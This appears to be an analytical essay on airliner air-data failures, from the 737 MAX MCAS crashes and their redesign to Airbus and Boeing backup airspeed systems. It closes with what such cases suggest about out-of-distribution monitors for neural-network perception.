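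The captain then handed control to the first officer. It is unclear how much either pilot understood about the trim by then. The first officer trimmed nose-up too briefly to reverse the MCAS commands, and the control column took steadily more force to hold. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing everyone on board.

The captain trimmed against the activations many times, which partly supports Boeing's assumption that pilots would counter each one. But the assumption did not cover what would happen when a tired or distracted pilot stopped trimming, or handed control to a colleague who did not know how much trim the aircraft needed.

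The KNKT attributed part of the outcome to the crew's poor coordination, manual handling and use of checklists, which instructors had already noted in training. It also found that the lack of information about MCAS had made a correct response harder. The previous evening's flight had landed safely although nobody in the cockpit knew about MCAS, so better information was not strictly necessary. Still, it could have spared the accident crew having to work out why the aircraft kept trimming itself.

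### The alert that most MAX aircraft lacked

Boeing had intended every MAX to display "AOA DISAGREE" if the vanes' readings differed by more than 10° for 10 seconds. The alert would have shown pilots and engineers that at least one vane was wrong, but it did not affect MCAS.

The angle-of-attack disagree alert did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft, because the display software enabled it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge, and most had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, a few months after the first deliveries. It judged that the missing alert did not affect safety and planned to fix the error in a later software update. Neither of the aircraft that crashed had a working alert.

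The KNKT thought the alert could have helped most after the previous flight, when the crew could have logged it and pointed the Jakarta engineers to the faulty sensor. That argument is strong because the aircraft spent the night on the ground between the two flights.

It is much less certain that the alert would have saved either aircraft in the air. A 21° or 60° difference would have triggered it, but the checklist at the time mainly warned of possible speed and altitude errors, which the crews could already see, and did not connect the vane to the stabiliser. The alert would have made the cause clearer, but it would also have added another message when the pilots already had too many.

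### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a false angle-of-attack reading to the runaway stabiliser procedure. Pilots were to use the cutout switches, and could first use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column. The FAA intended this as a temporary measure, and the MAX stayed in service while Boeing worked on the software.

Four months later, Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019) puts the accident at 05:44 UTC on 10 March. The following sequence is from the flight recorder, with the stabiliser position in trim units. Each unit equals one degree, and a lower number is more nose-down.

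| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left vane jumps to about 75° while the right reads about 15°; the left stick shaker starts | |
| 05:39:22 | The autopilot engages, and stays on for 33 seconds | |
| 05:40:00 | The first MCAS command begins | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:12 | The captain trims nose-up briefly | To 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | The second MCAS command begins | To 0.4 |
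| 05:40:28 | The pilots trim nose-up | To 2.3 |
| 05:40:35 | The first officer suggests the cutout switches, and the captain agrees | |
| 05:40:41 | MCAS issues another command, but the trim motor is off | No movement |
| 05:41:46 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and cannot | |
| 05:43:11 | The electric trim works again, and the pilots trim nose-up twice, briefly | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:43:20 | The last MCAS command begins | To 1.0 |
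| 05:43:44 | The recording ends | |

The first MCAS command moved the stabiliser by 2.5°, the maximum for a single command. The captain reversed only 0.3° of that before the next command.

The crew reached the cutout switches 35 seconds after the first command. By then, the stabiliser was still 2.3° more nose-down than when MCAS had first activated, and both pilots had to keep pulling hard on their columns.

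The crew needed to turn the trim wheel by hand to remove that error, but the force of the air on the tail made it too hard to turn. They had left the engines at take-off thrust, and the wheel became even harder to turn as the aircraft accelerated, soon exceeding its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The captain's display also showed a speed 20 to 25 knots too low.

The electric trim worked again at 05:43:11, so the pilots had evidently turned the cutout switches back on. That gave them a powerful way to raise the nose, but it also reconnected MCAS. They trimmed only briefly, and the last MCAS command followed about five seconds later.

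The new procedure failed even though the crew carried out its central step. Cutting out the trim motor stopped further movement but did not correct the movement that had already occurred. The instructions said pilots could trim before cutting out the motor, but on this flight doing so was close to essential.

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after satellite tracking data and wreckage linked the two accidents.

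### What the investigators disagreed about

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributes the crash to repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs that MCAS made in response to a false angle-of-attack reading. The American and French investigators accepted that MCAS played this role but objected to several other conclusions and omissions.

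Ethiopia's investigators blamed the false reading on electrical problems dating from the aircraft's production. The NTSB found instead that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and broken it off. The NTSB had given the investigators evidence for this, but their final report left it out.

The recorded data fit a bird strike better than an electrical fault. The vane's heater failed at almost the same moment as its reading jumped. Boeing describes this combination as typical of a bird strike, since a collision can swing the vane to a very high angle and cut off its heating current. The Ethiopian theory of an electrical fault had some basis, because the aircraft had a history of such faults, but it has to account for both the lost heating and the false angle.

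The Ethiopian report and the NTSB also disagreed about what the pilots had known. The report criticised the lack of documentation on MCAS for flight crews. The NTSB called this misleading, because Boeing had sent all MAX operators an explanation of MCAS and a procedure four months before the March 2019 crash. Both could be partly right, since the pilots' original manuals did leave MCAS out.

The most important dispute was over the crew's actions. The Aviation Week headline *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* sums up a common criticism of the report. The NTSB argued that the pilots could have recovered the aircraft by using the available procedures properly, in particular by reducing thrust and using more electric trim. France's BEA raised similar concerns about the crew's response, including their actions before MCAS first activated.

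When Ethiopia did not include the American comments in its report, the NTSB (2022) published them itself, and the BEA's *Safety investigation into the accident to the Boeing 737 registered ET-AVJ* (2023) followed a week later. Flightradar24 called this step highly unusual.

The NTSB and BEA had good reason to ask about the crew, because the recordings clearly show the thrust setting and the short trim inputs, both of which made the situation worse. These mistakes do not make the design any safer. But Boeing had relied on crews to respond well, so an investigation needed to explain why this one had not, particularly after airlines had been told about MCAS, and a report focused almost entirely on the aircraft does not do that.

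### The 2020 redesign

In November 2020, the FAA approved new flight control software and ordered operators to install it before flying the MAX again. Its order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), replaced the emergency instructions from 2018.

| Feature | Original MCAS | MCAS from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack input | One vane | Both vanes |
| If the vanes differ by more than 5.5° | Keeps using the selected vane | Does not activate |
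| Repeated commands | Possible five seconds after each pilot trim input | One activation each time the angle becomes high |
| Total movement | Up to 2.5° per command, with no overall limit | Up to 2.5° for the whole event |
| Effect on control | Could exceed what the column can counter | Stops while the column still gives enough control |

Boeing chose a 5.5° disagreement threshold because the two vanes never match exactly. Each has its own tolerances, and the air can briefly reach the two sides of the nose at different angles. A lower threshold would disable MCAS unnecessarily, and a higher one would let MCAS act on larger errors. The vanes differed by about 21° on Lion Air 610 and 60° on Ethiopian 302, so this check alone would have prevented MCAS from acting on either flight.

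Comparing the two vanes cannot catch every error. MCAS may still activate too early if one vane reads 5° too high and the other is correct. The comparison also misses the error if both vanes read 20° too high, because they agree. A separate filter guards against a signal that swings up and down without triggering the comparison, a pattern similar to the spikes on Qantas 72.

The limits on movement matter most when a false reading gets past these checks. Under the new rules, MCAS activates only if the measured angle rises from below the threshold to above it while the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, so a vane already stuck high when the flaps retract cannot start it. If MCAS activates, pilot trim pauses it but no longer allows it another full command. The angle has to fall well below the threshold before MCAS can activate again.

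For example, suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser 1.5° nose-down before a pilot trims against it. If the measured angle continues to rise, MCAS can add at most another 1°. The original version could have added 2.5°, and another 2.5° after the pilot's next correction.

When the vanes disagree, the aircraft disables MCAS and displays "SPEED TRIM FAIL", and the crew does not need to act. The "AOA DISAGREE" alert now works on every MAX, with or without the optional gauge. Boeing also revised or added eight procedures, and US airline pilots had to complete special MAX training before returning to the aircraft.

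While reviewing the original design, Boeing and the FAA found another possible cause of a runaway stabiliser, an extremely unlikely fault inside a flight control computer. Comparing the two angle-of-attack vanes would not catch this fault, because both vanes could be correct while the computer produced the wrong command. The two computers now check each other's trim commands and can stop a false one.

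The biggest change was to the assumption that had justified the single sensor. The FAA now required that, after any foreseeable stabiliser failure, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. This is a sound response to the accidents, and it still leaves pilots responsible for dealing with the failure.

### Identifying the bad vane

With the 2020 software, MCAS can ignore both vanes when they disagree, but the pilots still need a stall warning and correct speeds. A false signal from a vane could therefore still set off the stick shaker and corrupt the speed and altitude readings on one side.

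European regulators had pressed Boeing for an additional source of angle-of-attack information. In Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), the company describes its solution, the enhanced angle-of-attack system. The MAX still has two vanes, but five software monitors now check whether each one behaves as expected. Boeing gives three examples:

- As the nose rises at take-off, the vane should briefly swing to a high angle.
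- Once the aircraft has gained enough speed after take-off, the vane should read close to zero.
- A sudden jump to a very high angle together with a loss of heating current suggests that something has hit the vane.

These checks can identify which sensor is wrong. If one vane reads 21° after take-off and the other reads close to zero, the software can determine which value is plausible. That check would probably have caught the miscalibrated sensor on Lion Air 610, and the readings from Ethiopian 302 fit the pattern that the bird-strike check is designed to detect.

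When a monitor finds a fault, the software stops the false reading from reaching other systems or replaces it with a default value. The pilots' displays show "AOA FAIL" and identify the faulty vane as left or right. The system also includes a switch for silencing a stick shaker that goes off falsely. Canada's regulator had demanded the switch because the shaker's noise and vibration make the plane harder to fly. Boeing regards it as a backup for faults that the monitors miss.

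Boeing says it searched several million 737 flight records and found that the monitors would have caught every known vane failure. It also inserted faults during test flights, and its deputy chief pilot for the 737 reports that the system identified them correctly each time. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from the manufacturer, and a search of past failures is little evidence of how the monitors would handle kinds that have not happened yet. Boeing does not say how often the monitors would have rejected a healthy vane, which also matters to crews.

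Three of the five checks are public, and none of those three clearly covers a vane that freezes at a normal angle during the climb, as two vanes did on the Lufthansa A321. The other two checks may cover this case. The monitors also add less independence than a third physical sensor would, because they still rely on measurements from the same vanes.

### Certification and retrofit by the end of 2026

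The enhanced angle-of-attack system became a legal requirement through a compromise over two MAX models still awaiting certification. Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* reports that in December 2022 Congress waived a deadline for modern cockpit alerts but required safety improvements across the MAX fleet, including this system and a way to turn off false stall and overspeed warnings.

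Boeing completed the last planned certification flight for the largest model, the MAX 10, in July 2026. The test programme included the enhanced angle-of-attack system, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026). The FAA approved the smaller MAX 7 on 3 August. The FAA (2026) says it required updates to the MAX 7's flight control software and alerts, but does not mention the enhanced system by name.

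The FAA certified the MAX 10 with the enhanced system on 20 October 2026, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). That approval started the deadlines for the other models, which the agency had set out in FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025):

- From October 2027, the FAA may not issue an airworthiness certificate to a newly built MAX of any model without the improvements.
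- From October 2029, nobody may operate a MAX that lacks them.

Boeing has to pay for the changes. In *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, the FAA told airlines to install the latest approved updates as soon as maintenance allows and to expect instructions for fitting the new hardware after the MAX 10's approval. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that Boeing expected to begin delivering that model within months.

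At the end of 2026, most of the retrofit therefore remains to be done. Airlines can legally fly existing MAX aircraft without the enhanced system for almost three more years. On those aircraft, a single faulty vane should no longer cause the nose to be pushed down, but the captain may still have to fly with a false stall warning and an incorrect airspeed reading.

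## Can an aircraft keep its automation without trustworthy air data?

Some airliners can now keep their automation without trustworthy air data, at least for a while. An aircraft with blocked pitot probes still has data on its attitude, acceleration, ground speed, engine thrust and weight, and usually its angle of attack. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes upgraded A320s and A330s that use this data to keep the autopilot engaged even after losing all three air data references (ADRs).

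### The case for handing over

An autopilot acts on whatever speed it receives. If two readings conflict and nothing else can show which is right, the automation may adjust the engines and control surfaces using the wrong one. Disconnecting it stops this immediately. The autothrust probably responded to a wrong speed in two of the earlier A330 and A340 incidents.

Each fallback also adds logic that can have its own gap, as the 1.2-second hold on Qantas 72 did. Automation that stays engaged can hide a slow deterioration, so the crew may take over later, in a worse situation and with less idea of what went wrong.

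The weakness of this argument is that pilots have no better source of airspeed than the computers. They get the same false airspeed data, along with several alarms, and have to fly by pitch and thrust, which the computers can also measure. None of the 13 crews in the BEA's study seems to have carried out the memory items for flying this way.

### The case for continuing

An aircraft flying at 272 knots when a probe freezes will stay near that speed for some time if pitch and thrust remain suitable. The BEA's simulation of Air France 447 without stick inputs supports this. Because most blockages are brief, a simple automatic mode could handle much of the failure.

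After the A350 radome incident, the BEA concluded that the crew could have flown the approach with the automation engaged. It generally favours keeping the automation in such cases because this leaves the pilots more capacity for other work.

But continuing with automation is safe only if the computers can identify the bad data. The computers on the Lufthansa A321 with two frozen vanes did not, and a fallback speed calculated from those vanes would also have been wrong. The crew must also trust the system. The A350's pilots disconnected everything when the displayed speeds jumped, partly because they could not tell whether the system was working normally. They said a message saying the system was recalculating its sources would have reassured them.

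I think the case for keeping the automation on is stronger, provided it does less when it has less information. It can hold the wings level and the nose steady without airspeed, so false air data is little threat to those tasks, but it needs accurate airspeed to fly an approach to within a few knots.

### Fixed pitch and thrust

The simplest substitute for an airspeed reading is the pitch and thrust settings in the tables of the unreliable airspeed procedure. Using them doesn't require pitot data, but the pilot has to know the altitude, which comes from static pressure or a substitute such as satellite altitude.

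The method gives the autopilot no speed to follow. It also depends on the crew finding the right table. The A350's procedure linked only to an introductory page, and Air France had removed a shortcut from the pilots' tablets. The approach table stopped at 210 tonnes, so the crew, who expected to land at 248 tonnes, had to extrapolate. Airbus had left the tables out of the procedure because it thought A350 pilots were very unlikely to need them. It has since added the higher weights to the approach table.

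### Ground speed and a remembered wind

Satellite navigation and inertial sensors measure speed over the ground, which differs from true airspeed by the headwind or tailwind. In the earlier example of an iced A330 probe, the ground speed was 431 knots and the real headwind was 30 knots, so the correct true airspeed was 461 knots.

The wind value has to come from before the failure. The aircraft calculates wind from airspeed, so using a wind based on a false airspeed would only reproduce the same error. A stored wind avoids this problem but becomes less accurate as the aircraft moves into different air. If the headwind drops by 40 knots, the airspeed estimate will be 40 knots too high.

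*System And Method For Computing Mach Number And True Airspeed* (Anandappan and Nathan, 2015), a Honeywell patent application, proposes calculating both quantities from satellite, inertial and radio altimeter data. The results could check or replace the normal air data.

### Airspeed from the lift equation

A wing's lift depends on airspeed and angle of attack:

L = ½ ρ V² S · C_L(α)

Here ρ is the air density, V the true airspeed, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient at angle of attack α. Lift also equals the load factor n times the aircraft's weight, mg. Setting the two equal and solving for V gives

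V = √( 2nmg / (ρ S · C_L(α)) )

If ρ is sea-level air density, the result is equivalent airspeed, which is close to calibrated airspeed at low altitude. The estimate then does not need the aircraft's actual altitude.

During the radome incident, the A350 flew level at 12,000 feet and 230 knots, weighing 253 tonnes. Its wing area is about 443 m². Suppose the lift coefficient is zero at −2° and rises by 0.1 per degree. At an angle of attack of 4.5° it is 0.65, so

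V = √( 2 × 253,000 × 9.81 / (1.225 × 443 × 0.65) ) ≈ 119 m/s, or 231 knots.

I chose the lift curve and angle to produce this match, so it does not test the method. But the example shows how errors in the inputs affect the answer.

| Input error | Estimated speed | Error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 231 kt | None |
| Weight 10% too high | 242 kt | +11 kt |
| Angle of attack 1° too high | 215 kt | −16 kt |
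| Angle of attack 1° too low | 251 kt | +20 kt |
| 30° banked turn, with load factor left at 1 | 215 kt | −16 kt |

The speed estimate varies with the square root of weight, so a 1% error in weight changes it by only about 0.5%. Errors in angle of attack matter more, especially at high speed, where the angle is small and each degree is a larger share of it. At 320 knots, the same 1° overreading would lower this A350's estimate by about 39 knots.

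The equation links speed, weight and angle of attack, so any two can be used to check the third. The "CHECK GW" message before the Perpignan accident came from a similar calculation of weight. But the speed estimate is unreliable if the angle-of-attack vane freezes. With the angle stuck at 4.5°, the formula gives 231 knots in level flight, whatever the aircraft's actual speed.

### Airbus's backup speed displays

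Airbus first offered a Back-Up Speed Scale that shows angle of attack as coloured bands instead of a number. An Airbus representative told FlightGlobal in 2006 that the logic was "fly the green". The system also replaces pressure altitude with satellite altitude. Barthe (2007) wrote in Airbus's safety magazine that it was standard on the A380 but optional on the A320, A330 and A340.

Pilots could use the scale only below 25,000 feet, so it would not have helped at the altitude where Air France 447 lost its airspeed readings. The limit is probably there because a wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack at high Mach numbers, which would make the scale's bands wrong.

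The newer digital backup speed displays a number and works at all altitudes. It is calculated from angle of attack, weight, load factor and flap position, much as in the lift equation. Airbus gives its accuracy as ±15 knots, and the display puts a line through the last digit to show that it is approximate. In the A350 example, an error of about 0.9° in angle of attack would be enough to cause a 15-knot error in speed. A speed error of that size is tolerable in an A330's cruise, where the stall warning is around 40 knots away.

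Pilots can switch off the digital speed when the probes recover. An improved warning procedure also shows them the status of each ADR and which source to use.

### What the upgraded autopilot can do

The upgraded software checks the remaining ADRs against the digital backup speed, so the autopilot, flight director and autothrust no longer need two airspeeds that agree. They keep some functions even when no ADR is left.

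| Air data still available | What the automation can do after the upgrade |
|---|---|
| One ADR | Most functions remain, but not automatic landing |
| Digital backup speed only | The automation follows targets that the pilots select, such as a heading; it cannot land automatically |
| None, with flaps and slats retracted | It holds level flight and heading, and the autothrust aims for the middle of the safe speed range |

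Airbus does not explain how the autothrust finds the middle of the range without a speed reading. It may use pitch, which equals the angle of attack in unbanked level flight. If the nose has to rise to hold altitude, the aircraft is slowing down.

On Air France 447, the pitot probes iced up but the angle-of-attack vanes did not. An upgraded A330 would therefore probably have kept its autopilot at first, if its computers still accepted the vane readings when the measured speeds fell. Airbus has not published a simulation of that flight with the new software, so this is only an inference.

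Another upgrade limits how far pilots can raise the nose in alternate law with the flaps and slats retracted. The limit varies with altitude and applies to pitch, which the inertial sensors measure. It slows the loss of speed if a pilot keeps pulling back, but it cannot guarantee that the wing stays below the stalling angle.

Relatively few aircraft have the upgrades. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2023) described the digital backup speed as available on all Airbus aircraft since 2021. But Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) shows that relatively few had received it by early 2026, with the A380 version still in development.

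| Upgrade | A320 family | A330 |
|---|---|---|
| More robust autopilot | 52% | 25% |
| Digital backup speed | 31% | 11% |
| Pitch limit in alternate law | 20% | 0% |

Airbus provides the software free for compatible aircraft, and most installations take less than five hours, so cost is not an obvious obstacle. But some aircraft lack the necessary hardware.

Airbus says the autopilot upgrade has reduced disconnections after system failures by 70%. This figure includes failures of the flight management system and landing gear sensors. The flight management system causes most reported losses of automation, so the 70% may be a poor measure of the upgrade's effect on air data failures. Airbus also says the backup speed function activates more than once a day across the fleet, but doesn't say how many of these activations follow a real loss of airspeed data.

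### The A350's engine-based speed

The A350 has three ADRs, a standby instrument with its own pitot probe, and a backup speed that needs no pitot probe. The aircraft calculates this backup speed from angle of attack and weight at low Mach numbers, and from static pressure probes in the engines at high Mach numbers. This division makes sense because angle-of-attack errors matter most at high speed.

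The engine probes are far from the nose, so a collapsed radome affects them much less. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) also describes the engine as less sensitive to debris than a pitot tube. But the engine-based speed is reliable only if the fan turns at 40% or more of its reference speed, and an engine can fly through the same ice crystals as the pitot probes.

In the 2023 radome incident, the computers changed the source of the captain's speed 13 times. They never rejected more than three of the five sources at once, so the autopilot remained available throughout. In June 2022, a China Eastern A350 had a less severely damaged radome. One ADR drifted by up to about 7 knots, and the computers rejected it in the climb and accepted it again in the descent.

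If all four pitot-based sources fail, the A350 displays the backup speed on both sides but changes to direct law and loses its autopilot, according to the BEA. The upgraded A320 and A330 can keep their autopilots when only a backup speed remains, though they reach that point after losing just three ADRs.

A350 pilots can also select the backup speed by hand, but this changes only the display. The autopilot may then use a different speed from the one the pilot sees, and the crew gets an alert not to use the autopilot on that side.

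### The Boeing 787's synthetic airspeed

The Boeing 787 calculates a synthetic airspeed from angle of attack and inertial data and compares it with the speed its computers select from three pitot systems. A large difference triggers an "AIRSPEED UNRELIABLE" message and disconnects the autopilot.

The ATSB's *Erratic airspeed indications, Boeing 787-8, VH-VKE* (2017) describes a Jetstar flight from Melbourne to Singapore with 302 people on board. On 21 December 2015, the aircraft was at 40,000 feet north of Australia when ice crystals affected all three pitot systems. The measured airspeed fell well below the synthetic airspeed, and within five seconds the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to secondary mode.

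The readings returned to normal after about 17 seconds, but the aircraft stayed in secondary mode, which left the autopilot unavailable. The crew were four hours into an eight-hour flight and would have had to fly the rest by hand, so they diverted to Darwin.

The aircraft had a speed measurement independent of the pitot tubes throughout, but used it only to detect the failure, not to keep the autopilot or normal mode. The change of mode depended on the pitot speed alone. Twice, the computers treated that speed as missing because it dropped very low for more than 0.1 seconds. Boeing later increased how long the speed must stay that low, which makes the system less likely to react to a brief fault but does not give the autopilot another speed to use.

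The ATSB says crews can restore normal mode only on the ground after such an event. But it also describes a 787 crew who restored it in flight in March 2014, four minutes after a similar failure, by following a published procedure to switch the flight control computers off and on.

False airspeed can also change how the controls feel. The 787's control column becomes easier to move at low speed, so a false drop in airspeed while the aircraft is flying fast could lead a pilot to pull much too hard. The FAA warned crews against large, abrupt inputs, and Boeing limited how quickly the column can become easier to move.

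### How the methods compare

| Method | Inputs | Stated accuracy | What could make it fail too | Can the autopilot use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch and thrust tables | Attitude, thrust, weight, altitude, flap and gear position | None | Wrong weight or the wrong table | No |
| Back-Up Speed Scale | Angle of attack | Coloured bands only | A faulty vane | No |
| Digital backup speed | Angle of attack, weight, load factor, flap position | ±15 kt | A faulty vane or wrong weight | Yes, on upgraded aircraft |
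| A350 backup speed | Angle of attack and weight, or engine pressure | None | A faulty vane, wrong weight or low fan speed | Not if it is the only source left |
| 787 synthetic airspeed | Angle of attack and inertial data | None | A faulty vane | Only as a check on the pitot speed |

All of these systems are in service. Only the pitch and thrust tables provide a way to judge speed without a vane or any other sensor in the airflow.

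### Finding the faulty sensor

An estimate of airspeed can also show which sensor is wrong. In model-based fault detection, a computer predicts what a sensor should read and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. The difference is the residual:

r = measured speed − predicted speed

If the residual exceeds a threshold, the computer treats the sensor as suspect.

In the earlier case of two blocked probes, the measured speeds were 272, 100 and 97 knots. If the lift equation predicts 265 knots, the residuals are +7, −165 and −168 knots. A threshold of 30 knots rejects both blocked probes and keeps the correct one, which ordinary voting would have thrown out.

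The same comparison can expose frozen vanes. If an aircraft accelerates from 231 to 280 knots in level flight with its vanes stuck, the pitot speed rises but the predicted speed stays at 231. The 49-knot gap reveals a fault, but not whether it is in the vane, the pitot probe or the weight value. Locating the fault takes other comparisons, such as the plausibility checks in the 737 MAX's enhanced angle-of-attack system.

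The threshold is a compromise. Suppose the residual of a healthy probe varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 5 knots, and a faulty probe reads 20 knots too low.

| Threshold | False alarms per check of a healthy probe | Chance of missing the fault in one check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kt | 1 in 22 | 2% |
| 15 kt | 1 in 370 | 16% |
| 25 kt | 1 in 1.7 million | 84% |

With one check a second, the 15-knot threshold gives about ten false alarms an hour. A computer can avoid most of them by waiting for several large residuals in a row, but it then takes longer to catch a real fault. Waiting also doesn't help against a constant error, such as a weight that is 10% too high, which in the A350 example adds 11 knots to every prediction and so uses up most of the threshold. A completely blocked probe is easy to catch at any of these settings, but small or slowly growing errors are hard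 to catch.

A patent by Bridgewater, Salo and colleagues, *Alternative method to determine the air mass state of an aircraft*, describes such a system. The aircraft flies on its pitot speed while computers continuously compare that speed with a synthetic one calculated from angle of attack, inertial data, control surface positions, altitude and weight.

Other research uses neural networks to learn the normal relationship between sensors from recorded data. Ghanipoor, Murguia and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees*, trained one network for each sensor. They had only fault-free data, so they added artificial errors to it and taught each network to estimate the error in its own sensor and ignore errors in the others.

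Their mathematical guarantee limits how much a fault in one sensor can disturb the network assigned to another, which helps avoid blaming the wrong sensor. It does not guarantee that the right network will respond strongly enough to detect the fault, and the user must choose the threshold. The researchers tested the method only in a simulation of a vehicle's rolling motion.

### Estimators still in research

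The idea of calculating air data dates back to at least 1988, when a patent application, *Method for developing air data for use in flight control systems*, combined two independent estimates of angle of attack, one from inertial motion and the other from aerodynamic equations. *Synthetic Air Data* (Véras and Góes, 2022) compared several ways of estimating airspeed from inertial and satellite data, including a method that estimates airspeed and thrust together, and a Kalman filter, which repeatedly corrects a prediction with new measurements according to how uncertain each is.

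*Hybrid Air Data System Architecture* (2024) describes an air data system that is closer to practical use. The system includes synthetic estimates, and engineers have tested it in the laboratory and in flight, partly to gather evidence for certification.

Other researchers train neural networks to estimate air data. *An alternative neural airspeed computation method for aircrafts* uses flight records from a Boeing 737, reports good agreement with the measured airspeed, and proposes the network as a substitute when the pitot-static system fails. *Machine Learning–Aided Synthetic Air Data System for Commercial Aircraft* estimates ADR quantities such as altitude. Agreement on normal flights is only weak evidence that a network can replace a failed pitot-static system. If any of the network's inputs depend on the failed probe, its estimate may be wrong for the same reason as the ordinary display.

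In *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements*, Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026) used no external probes. They fixed 48 vibration sensors in a line inside a hollow steel cone about half a metre long and put it in a wind tunnel at Mach 5 and Mach 8. Air flowing over the cone makes its skin vibrate, and a neural network learned to estimate speed and angle of attack from 16-millisecond samples of the vibration.

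After smoothing, the average errors were below 2.27 metres per second (0.21%) for speed and 0.44° for angle of attack. In the A350 example, a 0.44° error would shift the airspeed estimate by 7 or 8 knots.

The 0.21% speed result measures how closely the network matched the tunnel's own speed figure, not the true speed, and that figure may be off by about 7%. The researchers also trained the network on the beginning and end of each of the 16 runs and tested it on the middle, so it had already seen very similar conditions. A harder test would use entirely new runs. Using the method on an airliner would also require results at subsonic speeds, with engine vibration, turbulence and ice.

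## What do these cases show about learned systems that receive anomalous inputs?

Engineers wrote the rules for the computers in these cases by hand. A learned system, such as a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image, gets its behaviour from training examples instead. The accidents are therefore not direct evidence about learned systems, but they do show that handling a bad input takes three decisions, each of which can go wrong on its own.

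| Decision | An air data case where it went wrong | The same decision in a learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Is something wrong? | The frozen vanes on the Lufthansa A321 gave plausible readings, so no monitor noticed them in time | Does this input resemble the training examples? |
| What should the system trust? | The A321's computers then rejected the one correct vane | Which of several models or sensors is right? |
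| How should it react? | Air France 447 stayed without stall protection after its probes recovered | Should it continue, stop, hand over or switch to a simpler controller? |

Most comparisons between these flights and neural networks are analogies, so each needs separate evidence from learned systems. In a few cases, researchers have adapted aviation methods to neural networks.

### How an out-of-distribution detector works

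A learned model tends to work well on inputs that resemble its training examples and less predictably on others. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a monitor that scores each input by how far it lies from the training data and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold.

Suppose the training images have an average brightness of 120, with a standard deviation of 20. A simple detector can score each image by the distance of its brightness from 120, divided by 20. If brightness follows a normal distribution, a threshold of 2.6 rejects about 1% of ordinary images. An image with a brightness of 180 scores 3.0, so the detector rejects it.

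Engineers usually set an anomaly detector's threshold from the training data, because they have few examples of the anomalies that matter. This determines roughly how often the detector will reject ordinary inputs, but not how often it will miss a dangerous one.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested such a detector on a network that finds runways during landing. The network was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 images of 79 others. The detector measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, disorder and number of edges, and rejected the image if any of the four fell outside the range learned from training.

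When a detector rejects any input that fails at least one of several tests, the false rejections add up. If each range left out 1% of ordinary images and the four properties varied independently, the detector would reject 3.9% of them. It rejected 19% of the test images, probably in part because 22 runways are too few to show how much other runways can vary.

The researchers also tried two other monitors. One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the network's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for. The other looked for out-of-model-scope inputs, which the network is likely to get wrong, by comparing values inside the network with those recorded during correct detections. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

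| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Errors among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The OOD detector rejected correct outputs almost as often as wrong ones, so on these images its alarms were a poor guide to whether the network was wrong. With all three monitors running, the system discarded 41% of the images, but the error rate among the rest fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too much for safety-critical use.

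The network was small, the detector was deliberately simple, and the test counted the network's runway detection as wrong unless it closely matched the runway's position. Most of the images were ordinary, while an OOD detector is meant for abnormal ones. When the researchers strongly defocused the images, the network failed on 62% of them and the detector rejected every image. But with a moderate "frosted" blur, the detector missed 85% of the network's errors. Its performance depended on whether the damage changed one of the four properties it measured.

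An input can also look normal and still lead the model to a wrong answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the network's internal representation contains the features its answer normally depends on, and discarding the answer if they are missing. The problem it addresses is closer to that of a vane frozen at 4.5°, which a plausibility check on any single reading would miss.

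Another approach sets the threshold from known failures. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) used 50 simulated flights that ended in an unsafe state. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, compares it with the recorded failures and alerts the pilot if they are similar enough. The user chooses an acceptable miss rate, say 10%, and in the simulations the actual rate stayed below that limit.

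That guarantee is useful, but it doesn't limit false alarms, and it applies only to failures similar to the recorded ones. Airbus's engineers had never considered the repeated spikes on Qantas 72, so they would not have included them in such a collection.

### How often would a false alarm trigger the fallback?

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can be too high for a system that checks its inputs continuously. At a rate of 1% per check, a healthy system that checks once a second would produce an average of 36 false alarms an hour. If it checked 30 camera images a second, it would produce 1,080.

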